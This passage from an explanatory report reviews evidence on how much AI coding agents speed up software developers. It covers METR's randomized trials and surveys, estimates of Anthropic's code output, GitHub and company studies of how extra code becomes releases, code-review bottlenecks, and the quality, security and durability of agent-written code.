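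Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. The developers recorded their screens, reported their hours and earned $150 an hour. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin toss, they couldn't appear more productive just by writing longer code or splitting one task into several, as developers can in studies that count lines of code or pull requests.

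On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They used Cursor's agent in 55% of these tasks and its chat window in 48%, so the trial tested a mix of delegating work to AI and asking it for advice.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, which adds about 23 minutes to a two-hour job. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, but they had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

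### Why did AI slow them down?

Developers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who judged its usefulness correctly should have lost no time. Over-optimism is therefore part of the explanation. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible factors in all, using the recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks, and found evidence for five:

- The developers expected too much of AI and so probably used it where it didn't help.
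- They knew their projects very well. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they had most experience with.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI sometimes made odd changes in unrelated parts of the code.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to its code.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why a strange-looking line had to stay for the sake of older versions.

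In terms of the break-even formula, these experts could do the tasks fairly quickly by hand, the AI often failed, and its work needed careful checking. Three quarters of the developers read every line it wrote. On tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

The researchers found evidence against six other explanations. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI, so unfamiliar editors did not cause the slowdown. Most developers had used the best models then available. The slowdown was almost the same whether measured from screen recordings or from the hours developers reported, and developers rarely broke the rules.

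The evidence on the remaining ten factors was mixed. For example, having AI may have led developers to do more than the task required, but those who reported doing so were slowed down less than the others. Practice might also have helped. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI, but a second developer later reported having that much too, and including him removed the gain. These comparisons are at most suggestive because the study had only 16 developers.

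It is also unclear why the developers felt faster. Some said working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for speed, though others noticed no difference in effort. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, perhaps because they were willing to give up some time for easier work.

Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings. It provides little evidence about small new projects or unfamiliar code, where developers have less of an advantage over the AI, and none about later models.

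### The trial that developers didn't want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents were spreading. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who completed more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), which made them about 1.2 times as fast. New recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more), which made them about 1.04 times as fast. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

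METR regards this as only very weak evidence of how much AI helped, mainly because selection effects meant that the people and tasks in the trial were no longer typical. One developer said he held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, because under random assignment he might have to do them without AI.

A trial can miss a large speedup if developers withhold the tasks that AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will show no effect.

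The trial had several other problems, and they don't all distort the result in the same direction.

| Problem | Likely effect on the measured time saving |
|---|---|
| Some developers refused to do half their work without AI | Too small, because keen users of AI probably gain the most |
| Between 30% and 50% of developers withheld some tasks | Too small, because they held back tasks where they expected AI to help most |
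| Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour | Too small, because lower pay probably led more people to refuse or withhold tasks |
| Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI | Too small, if they gave up on the slowest ones |
| Some worked on other things while an agent ran | Too small if they counted the waiting time, too large if they forgot time spent supervising |
| Code quality, tests and documentation differed with and without AI | Too small if the work with AI was better, too large if it was worse |
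| Some chose different kinds of task to suit agents | May be accurate for those tasks but overstate the gain in value |

METR thinks that refusals and withheld tasks affected the result most, and that developers therefore probably saved more time than the trial measured. After talking to participants, it also thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

The refusals show that some developers value AI enough to turn down paid work rather than go without it, but they may value it for reasons other than speed. Most of the developers whom AI had slowed down in the first trial also chose to keep using it.

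### What people report

People report far larger gains than the trials measured. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more value people produced, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time, but the interval for returning developers in the trial reached only 38% less time at its most favourable end.

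The tools improved between the trial and the survey, but there are other reasons for the difference. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have had unusually strong views on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public examples of the work for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

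Records of people's work avoid some of the problems of relying on memory. Amy Deng of METR collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven colleagues in January 2026. A language model read each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. Deng divided this estimate by the time the colleagues had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

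Deng treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human ones, but most were too high, and Deng had only 34 human estimates to check them against. The transcripts also leave out work people did without the agent. In Deng's example, someone who is four times faster for half the day and no faster for the rest does 2.5 times as much work.

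The colleague with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others ran little more than one. METR's trials would have missed much of this kind of gain because they timed tasks one by one. The extra tasks may also have been less valuable.

### Why the time "saved" is often not a saving

A large multiplier can come from work that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher with a 40-hour week spends one hour having an agent build a dashboard for her data, and the other 39 on her normal work. Building the dashboard by hand would have taken ten hours, so she would never have done it. If the dashboard counts as ten hours of work, she has done 49 hours' work in 40 and is about 1.2 times as fast. But she has not saved ten hours, because she would not have spent them. If the dashboard is worth only half an hour of her normal work to her, she has produced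 slightly less of value than in a week without AI.

METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks", meaning people do them only because they take so little effort with AI. They seem to be common. One of Deng's colleagues reviewed eight pull requests and would not have done about 3.5 of them without AI. Those made up 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand.

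METR's note separates three measures of the gain. Suppose an engineer spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing four documents and the other four making four pull requests. AI then halves the time each pull request takes, so the engineer makes eight in the same four hours.

| What to measure | AI makes pull requests twice as fast | AI makes pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the tasks of a day before AI | +33% | +67% |
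| Value produced | +41% | +124% |
| Speed on the tasks of a day with AI | +50% | +200% |

The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, so the engineer does it 33% faster. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so by that measure the gain is 50%. The gain in value is between the two, because the extra pull requests are worth something, but the engineer didn't think they were worth the time before AI. The 41% figure assumes that documents and pull requests are equally important and that each is worth less without the other. In the right-hand column, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. The bigger the speed-up on single tasks, the more the overall figure depends on which tasks are counted.

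The survey shows the same pattern, with a larger gain in speed than in value. METR had expected an even wider gap. In ordering the three measures, METR also assumed that people know where AI helps them and choose their tasks accordingly, which the developers in the first trial did not do.

Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. Three language models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken by hand, and Epoch used the middle estimate. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours by hand, up from 2% a year earlier and about 1% in late 2025.

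These contributors could hardly have written all that code by hand in the time. But on three quarters of their working days, the estimate was below 12 hours. For a typical pull request, the highest of the models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch treats the figures as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

### Eight times the code at Anthropic

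Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), METR's Thomas Kwa asks how much more research this lets each person do. Code is only one part of research, and more of it helps less if the thinking, writing and discussion stay the same. A standard economic formula expresses this as

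gain in output = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. If coding took half the time, doubling the code raises output by 41%. Eight times as much code is three doublings, which gives 2.8 times the output.

The result depends heavily on what the new code is like and on how much of the job was coding.

| Assumption | Gain in a researcher's output |
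|---|---|
| Coding took half the time, and new code is as useful as old | 2.8 times |
| The same, but AI speeds up high-stakes code much less than routine code | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| The same again, but AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| Coding took a quarter of the time, and new code is as useful as old | 1.7 times |
| Coding took three quarters of the time, and new code is as useful as old | 4.8 times |

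Kwa calculated the first three rows, assuming for simplicity that coding takes up half of working time in each. The last two rows use the same formula with other shares. The figure of 1.83 comes from METR's first trial, where developers wrote more lines with AI, but it is a rough estimate based on ten developers and older models.

When researchers produce eight times as much code, their hourly coding speed may have risen by more or less than eight times, depending on how coding relates to their other work. If the two depend strongly on each other, faster coding leads researchers to spend more of their time on the other work, so they must code about 23 times as fast. If one can largely replace the other, they spend nearly all their time on code and need to be only about four times as fast. The gain in research output is similar in both cases, 2.75 and 3.07 times, which is why Kwa prefers to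 start from the amount of code.

Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5 times, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. He accepts that the gain could be below two times if much of the new code is padding or barely useful, or if researchers write code because it has become fun. His examples from METR include a web page that shows how all of a project's tasks depend on one another.

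METR later looked for the effect in Anthropic's results instead of its code. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks on this between August and October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A company's pace also depends on computing power and on experiments that agents run, so it does not measure how fast its developers work.

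### Trials since mid-2026

Recent trials mostly compare one AI tool with another, perhaps because few developers will now work without any. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, and randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

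Better models have made less visible difference in everyday work. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these users on GitHub with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. The share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, which could easily be chance. Across six other model upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

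The two results are compatible. Everyone in METR's pilot had the same task and could keep improving the result, so a better model could make a visible difference. Hua counted whatever pull requests people chose to make. More than nine in ten were merged anyway, usually by their own authors, so the merge rate could hardly rise. The number of pull requests also doesn't show whether developers took on harder jobs with the better model.

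In a smaller study, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a simple browser game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately. All the students then had to extend their own code with only the chatbot. The agent group lost most of its advantage and also understood its code less well. Some of the time an agent saves on a first version may be lost later if the person has to continue without the agent.

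The largest recent trial involved people who write code for research. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months, 400 social scientists randomly assigned to receive Claude Code had started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. The extra projects may still lead to papers, since six months is a short time to finish one. They may also be projects the researchers would not previously have thought worth starting.

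### How much faster are developers in late 2026?

Coding agents probably save most developers time by now. The late 2025 trial leaned that way even though it lacked many of the people and tasks likely to gain most, and models have improved a great deal since. The slowdown measured in early 2025 came from experts using older tools on their own code. That result is still good evidence that people can misjudge AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

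The size of the gain is much less certain. The savings of 4% and 18% are probably too low for current agents, and a threefold speed-up is probably too high for useful work. For a developer who uses agents heavily, an estimate between a modest gain and a doubling of useful output seems reasonable, but the upper part of that range rests mainly on people's own estimates and on models of how code turns into value. Gains are likely to be largest on new projects and unfamiliar code, and smallest where an expert maintains a large project to high standards.

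No single figure applies to every developer, partly because researchers measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, with a typical study using about five. Faster coding also doesn't lead to an equal increase in finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that code review reduced the gains from agents at 718 firms.

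A developer or team can get an answer more relevant to their own work by repeating METR's first trial on a small scale. They would list tasks they plan to do whether or not they can use AI, toss a coin to decide if AI is allowed on each one, and record the time until the work passes review. A few dozen tasks would reveal only a large difference, and the developers would have to do about half of them without AI.

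## Why does more code not become as much finished software?

Faster coding benefits users only if the later steps keep up, because someone still has to check the code, combine it with the rest of the program and publish it. The pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage that reaches the finished product. Two large studies, one of developers on GitHub and one of software teams inside companies, put it well below 100%.

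### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues matched GitHub developers with similar developers from a year earlier and measured six kinds of output. The table shows how much more people produced 21 to 30 weeks after adopting each generation of tools.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
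| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

Together, the three generations raised commits by about 180%, projects by about 50% and releases by about 30%, so the percentage increase in releases was about a sixth of that in commits. However, these totals are sums of separate estimates. The autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, so no single group of developers showed the whole rise.

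The increase in lines of code is partly misleading because agents tend to write wordier code, which adds lines without adding commits or releases. The average commit did not shrink, which suggests that developers weren't raising the number of commits by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

The percentages are averages across developers. With agents working alongside them, the least active quarter made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more. Total output therefore rose less than the averages suggest. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 50 to 55, their average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises only 12%.

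The release figures are the least certain. Demirer and colleagues had to exclude anyone who hadn't published a release in the 11 weeks before adopting a tool, which removed about seven in eight agent users. If an agent helped one of them publish a first release, that release doesn't count towards the 30%. The effect also varied by tool. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimate for Codex users was close to zero.

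Developers may adopt a tool just as they get busy, so their output could rise even if the tool didn't help. To see how much this matters, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software to run on any machine. Docker's adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if busyness caused that whole increase, it would explain only a small part of the 109% rise with agents.

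The study covers only public projects, so it misses companies' private software. In November 2025, the researchers' method detected only 24% of the people using agents that work alone, although the people it detected did 73% of their agent work in public. Demirer and colleagues disclose that one of them, Musolff, is a paid research consultant for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and supplied some of the data.

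### More apps, but no more use

More software is reaching the app stores, as we would expect if agents help people finish more of it. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. On Google Play, a long decline ended in early 2025 and was followed by a modest recovery. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

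Total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues took each month's new apps in the three larger stores and added up their downloads or ratings from the first three months. The totals were flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The data can't show whether this is because the extra apps are poor or because good apps are struggling to get noticed among so many others.

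Demirer and colleagues seem to go too far in arguing that the extra apps did not give people a better choice. Their reason is that a smaller share found an audience. The share of iPhone apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but if the number of new apps doubled over the same period, a third more apps reached that level than before. Ratings are also a poor measure of an app built for a club or a small business, which can be useful with only a handful of users.

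### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which the stage that improves least limits the whole process. At each stage, people combine their own effort with the previous stage's output. For example, they turn a set of commits into a pull request by checking the commits, describing them and fitting them together.

The benefit of extra code depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. Above one, enough of either input can make up for almost any shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 for software, so extra code is a poor replacement for human effort.

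With that elasticity and equal weights for the two inputs, chosen here for illustration, output is

(0.5X⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code shrinks the first term from 0.5 to 0.0625, while the second stays at 0.5. Their sum falls from 1 to 0.5625, which gives an output of 1.21, a gain of 21%. Ten times the code makes the first term almost zero and raises output by 26%. More code than that makes almost no difference, because the second term is still 0.5 and output can never exceed 1.26. At that point, 10% more human effort would raise output by nearly 10%.

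The equal weights matter a great deal. The values that best fit the autocomplete data give code a weight of 0.75. With that weight, doubling the code would raise output by 43%, and unlimited code would raise it by 59%. But those figures are for a single stage, and there are five steps between lines of code and a release. If the formula is applied at each step, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

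For autocomplete, which only speeds up writing code, the fitted model predicts 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. If agents working alongside developers also helped only with writing code, the model would predict 20% more pull requests and 9% more releases, but the measured gains were 65% and 20%. Agents therefore seem to help with later stages as well, and a gain near the end of the process increases releases more than an equal gain at the start because fewer stages follow it.

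Demirer and colleagues treat the exercise as suggestive. They fitted two numbers to five results from one tool and assumed that every stage works the same way. They also held human effort fixed, although developers can use the time they save on coding for the later stages. If that raised H by a quarter, the ceiling in the equal-weights example would rise from 26% to 57%.

The formula Kwa used for Anthropic's researchers corresponds to an elasticity of one and puts no ceiling on output. With that formula, eight times the code gave 2.8 times the output, compared with only 1.26 times here. Estimates of how much agents raise a company's output therefore depend heavily on the elasticity, which researchers have only begun to measure.

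### Inside companies

Chen and Stratton studied the private software that is missing from the GitHub data, using records from Jellyfish, a platform that companies use to track their engineers' work. The August 2026 version of the paper covers about 300 million work events, from coding to meetings, at 718 firms. They compared the change at each firm after it adopted AI tools with the change at firms that adopted later or not at all.

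The researchers counted finished work in Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks and close each one once its code is in use. Agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but completed tasks did not rise significantly, and the estimates ruled out a gain above 12%. To check whether tasks had become bigger, the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each would take an engineer, and found that the average predicted time did not change.

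The gains in code output are smaller than in the GitHub study, probably because Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including engineers who rarely used the tools.

Woodruff (2026) writes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that a revised version from 14 November has five more months of data and reports larger gains.

| After adopting agents | August version (718 firms) | November version (655 firms) |
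|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Completed tasks | No significant change; gain above 12% ruled out | +14%, borderline significant |
| Time from submitting a pull request to approval | Longer | +56% |
| Comments per change | More | +39% |

The newer estimate for completed tasks is above the upper limit in the August version. The difference may be due to more months with better agents or to the change in the sample of firms. In the November figures, the gain in completed tasks was almost two fifths as large as the gain in pull requests.

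Neither version can rule out that firms made other changes when they adopted agents. Chen and Stratton assume that the timing of adoption had little to do with how a firm was growing, because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others. That is plausible, but Woodruff points out that companies that pay to analyse their engineering may be better organised than most.

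The August version found no significant change in employment. It ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in the firms' total staff, but the number of engineers could have fallen by as much as 13.8%. The November version estimates that firms put 23% less labour into coding and 43% more into review.

### Is review the bottleneck?

Chen and Stratton conclude that code review limits the gains from agents. In the November data, pull requests waited 60% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 59% longer. One junior engineer told them that only one senior colleague could approve changes to their project, and that this colleague reviewed the engineer's work about once a week, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August version.

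Faster review might not produce much more software, because developers also have to work out what users need, find faults, attend meetings and write documentation. Writing and testing code takes up only about 25% to 35% of development work, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). If it took 30% and agents cut that to zero, a team could do at most 43% more work in the same time, even with no delay in review.

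The GitHub results suggest that the bottleneck depends on the tool. Autocomplete raised commits by 36%, pull requests by 11% and releases by 10%, so the gain shrank almost entirely before anyone else could review the code. With agents working alongside developers, pull requests rose by 65% and releases by 20%, so much of the gain was lost between pull requests and releases. Review by colleagues is one possible reason, but people usually merged their own pull requests in the GitHub data that Hua studied. Public projects may lack time to test a release, or a good reason to publish one, more than they lack reviewers.

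Reviewers may also be slow because the code is worse. Pipeline Mag reports that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while pull requests stayed the same size. In that case, companies would gain more from better first drafts than from more reviewers. Stricter approval rules could also slow reviews. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed said their company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code after such code caused outages.

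Some of the extra code may be worth little. METR gives examples of jobs that people do only because an agent makes them easy. These jobs would add pull requests, but if a team never listed them in Jira, its count of completed tasks would not rise. This would lower the measured pass-through even if reviewers had unlimited time.

Other gains may not appear in the counts. Jellyfish suggests that engineers spend some of the time they save on testing, more thorough reviews and cleaning up old code. This work could improve software without increasing the number of tasks or releases. The November version found no significant change in bug reports per developer, which gives little support to a large improvement in quality, but bug reports don't measure how easy code is to maintain. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

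Slow consumer adoption can explain the app-store result but not the result from companies, because a task counts as completed when the code goes into use, whether or not customers notice.

Both studies may also have ended too early. Releases on GitHub rose gradually over the 30 weeks after people adopted agents, as one would expect if finishing a product takes longer than writing its code. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American manufacturers using industrial AI lost productivity at first and gained later, as they adjusted their production. Their data are from 2017 and 2021, before language-model agents, but software firms may face similar adjustments. The higher November estimate for completed tasks fits this explanation.

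Review is therefore a well-documented delay in companies that use agents, and probably one important reason why little of the extra code there becomes finished software. Researchers don't yet know how much of the gap review causes. To find out, they would need to speed up review for some randomly chosen teams and count what those teams finish.

### Can AI speed up review?

If code review is the bottleneck, AI that reviews code should help more than AI that writes more of it. The experience of the software company Assembled offers some support. After its engineers began using agents, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16, and they merged only slightly more pull requests than before. The company then built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026), written by Assembled's co-founder and chief technology officer,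 calls the early results very promising.

The Indian health company Tata 1mg followed 300 engineers for a year as they adopted an in-house tool that helped write code and reviewed it. AgileEngine's *Evidence-based guide to AI-assisted software development in production* reports that review became 31.8% quicker and attributes this to the automated reviewer. As with Assembled, this is one company's experience, and quicker review does not necessarily mean more finished software.

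Having such tools has not been enough elsewhere. In the November data, 79% of firms had adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing, and it got slower. Hiring is not a quick solution either, because people who already knew the code did 83% of reviews, and new employees need time to learn it.

Chen and Stratton simulated software output through 2031. If review continues at its present pace, output rises by 58% and then levels off, but if review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341%. These five-year projections are much less reliable than the measured effects, but they suggest how much companies might gain by automating review.

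That prospect gives managers a reason to push for faster approvals, and Woodruff warns that a team can get them either by making changes easier to understand or by approving changes that nobody understands. Because approval time falls either way, a company testing an automated reviewer would also need to track the faults that reach users for months, since some take that long to appear.

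## Do the gains leave later costs in quality and skill?

After a team merges an agent's code, someone has to read it, change it and fix its faults, perhaps for years. The time this takes reduces what the agent saved at the start. Developers may also learn less from code they didn't write. The evidence of lasting harm is mixed for code quality and more worrying for developers' skills, and most of it concerns agents from 2025.

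### Speed and complexity

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared monthly changes in GitHub projects that began receiving pull requests from agents, mostly between April and July 2025, with changes in similar projects that had not adopted agents. An automated checker counted warnings about likely problems in the code and scored its cognitive complexity, or how hard it is to follow. The researchers analyzed projects with no sign of earlier AI tools separately from those that had already used AI code editors such as Cursor.

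| Average change after adopting agents | No earlier AI tools (401 projects) | Already used AI editors (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% | No significant change (+3%) |
| Lines added per month | +77% | No significant change (−6%) |
| Warnings | +18% | Not significant (+19%) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Share of lines that are comments | No significant change (+4%) | +22% |

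In projects new to AI, commits more than doubled in the first month, but the gain then shrank. Projects that already used AI editors got only a brief boost. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these projects had already made the easy gains. They were also more popular and busier, so reviewing and combining changes probably took more effort.

Code complexity rose in both groups, even where the speed gain didn't last. The estimates adjust for the amount of code, so growth alone shouldn't explain the rise. But in the projects with AI editors, complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so agents may not have caused all of it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A complexity score doesn't measure how much time developers lose. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), another before-and-after study of open-source projects, found neither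 a lasting productivity gain nor a decline in code quality.

### How soon do people rewrite agents' code?

Early rewriting could be a sign of poor code. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,560 commits from each of five agents and 1,560 from humans, all from merged pull requests. After three days, nearly half of the human commits still had every added line unchanged. The share was lower for every agent, both then and after one and three weeks.

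The differences were small. In random pairs of one human commit and one agent commit, the human one survives better 5 to 14 percentage points more often than the agent one does. Popescu and colleagues followed the first substantive commit in each pull request, so some of the early rewriting may be ordinary revision before the merge.

A line of code may change because it was wrong, because the project's needs changed, or because a formatting tool split it in two. If people use agents for rough first versions and new projects, that code will change quickly whether an agent or a person writes it. Unchanged code isn't necessarily good, since the project may have been abandoned.

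Estimates of how long code lasts also depend on what counts as rewriting. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, followed 32.5 million lines in 120 projects. Half of the lines were gone within 3.0 years, or within 1.3 years if moved and edited lines are counted as gone. About a quarter of lines disappeared with their whole file or in a large edit, probably because of a decision about a feature rather than a fault in the line.

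*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked agent and human code in the same 215 projects after it was merged. By the end of 2025, developers had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones. These figures give every pull request equal weight. When every line was given equal weight instead, the difference was no longer significant.

Rahman and colleagues use an invented example to show why the weighting matters. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each, which nobody changes. The share of code that has changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does.

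The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rahman and colleagues found no difference in the first two weeks, and Popescu and colleagues found only a small one in the first three. Neither study supports the fear that projects soon throw away most of the agent code they merge.

Bug fixes are a clearer sign of quality problems. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for pull requests that corrected a fault in an earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.7% of merged agent pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (interval 1.10 to 2.39). An AI judge identified most of the fixes, and a person who checked a sample of those it flagged found that about 90% were correct.

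That is roughly one or two extra fixes per 100 merged pull requests. In about 70% of cases, the agent that made the mistake also submitted the fix. This saves people some work, but someone may still have to notice the mistake and review the fix.

Reversal rates also differ between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted a reversal within 90 days for 6.1% of pull requests from Codex, 11.5% from humans and 14.5% from Devin. It searched commits to each pull request's most-changed file for messages that suggested a reversal, so it may have counted reversals of other people's changes and missed cases where developers removed code without saying so.

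### Are there more security flaws?

Kraishan also searched the code added by 8,933 pull requests for patterns associated with security flaws. At least one appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Agents less often wrote passwords or access keys directly into the code or used commands that run text as code. But the differences were negligible per line of code.

Claude Code was the exception, with suspicious patterns in 9.5% of its pull requests. However, its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans, so there was more code that could contain a flaw.

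This is mildly reassuring, but a pattern search can't confirm that an attacker could exploit the flaws it finds. It also misses flaws that depend on context, such as a page that shows a customer's records without checking who is asking. People may have given agents the safer tasks, and the data end in July 2025.

Uncaught flaws in AI-written code can stay there for a long time. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automated checks on about 302,600 commits that carried signs of AI authorship. They found 484,366 problems, of which 89% were code smells, meaning code that works but is likely to be harder to maintain. Of the problems they tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. In one case, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant it never defined, which caused an error when the program ran. A maintainer fixed it three weeks later.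 The study has no comparison with human-written code, so it can't show whether people's mistakes last as long.

### Do developers become careless?

If people trust agents too much, they may test and review less. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after the projects adopted agents, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agent activity. Pull request descriptions became 77% longer, and all three measures of testing improved somewhat. Developers' coding effort stayed about the same.

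Reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient both in projects that adopted agents and among the 228 controls, so the arrival of agents in a project was probably not the cause. People in the control group may have used AI privately, though, so AI could still have contributed to the trend in both groups. Agents may have written the longer descriptions themselves, so the added length is weak evidence that developers became more careful.

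By contrast, *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026), a study of 11,097 projects, found that review depth rose by 5.3% after projects adopted agents. It measured whole projects, while Awan followed individual developers, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Developers report changing how they review code when agents write much of it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 69% of 202 survey respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' code. Only 7% said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI code in roughly the same way as others, while 57% said they paid more attention to whether the changes were needlessly large or complex.

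Agents may also change who takes part in open-source projects. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in the number of human contributors, but newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points as soon as projects adopted agents. The number of newcomers may not have fallen, because total participation may have grown. But if agents take the small, simple jobs newcomers usually start with, projects could later have fewer people who know the code well enough to review it. *From Conversation to Contribution* reports that the average share of contributors who were active rose from 78.9% to 86.8% after AI adoption, but the rise was not consistent across groups of projects.

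### What do people learn when AI does the work?

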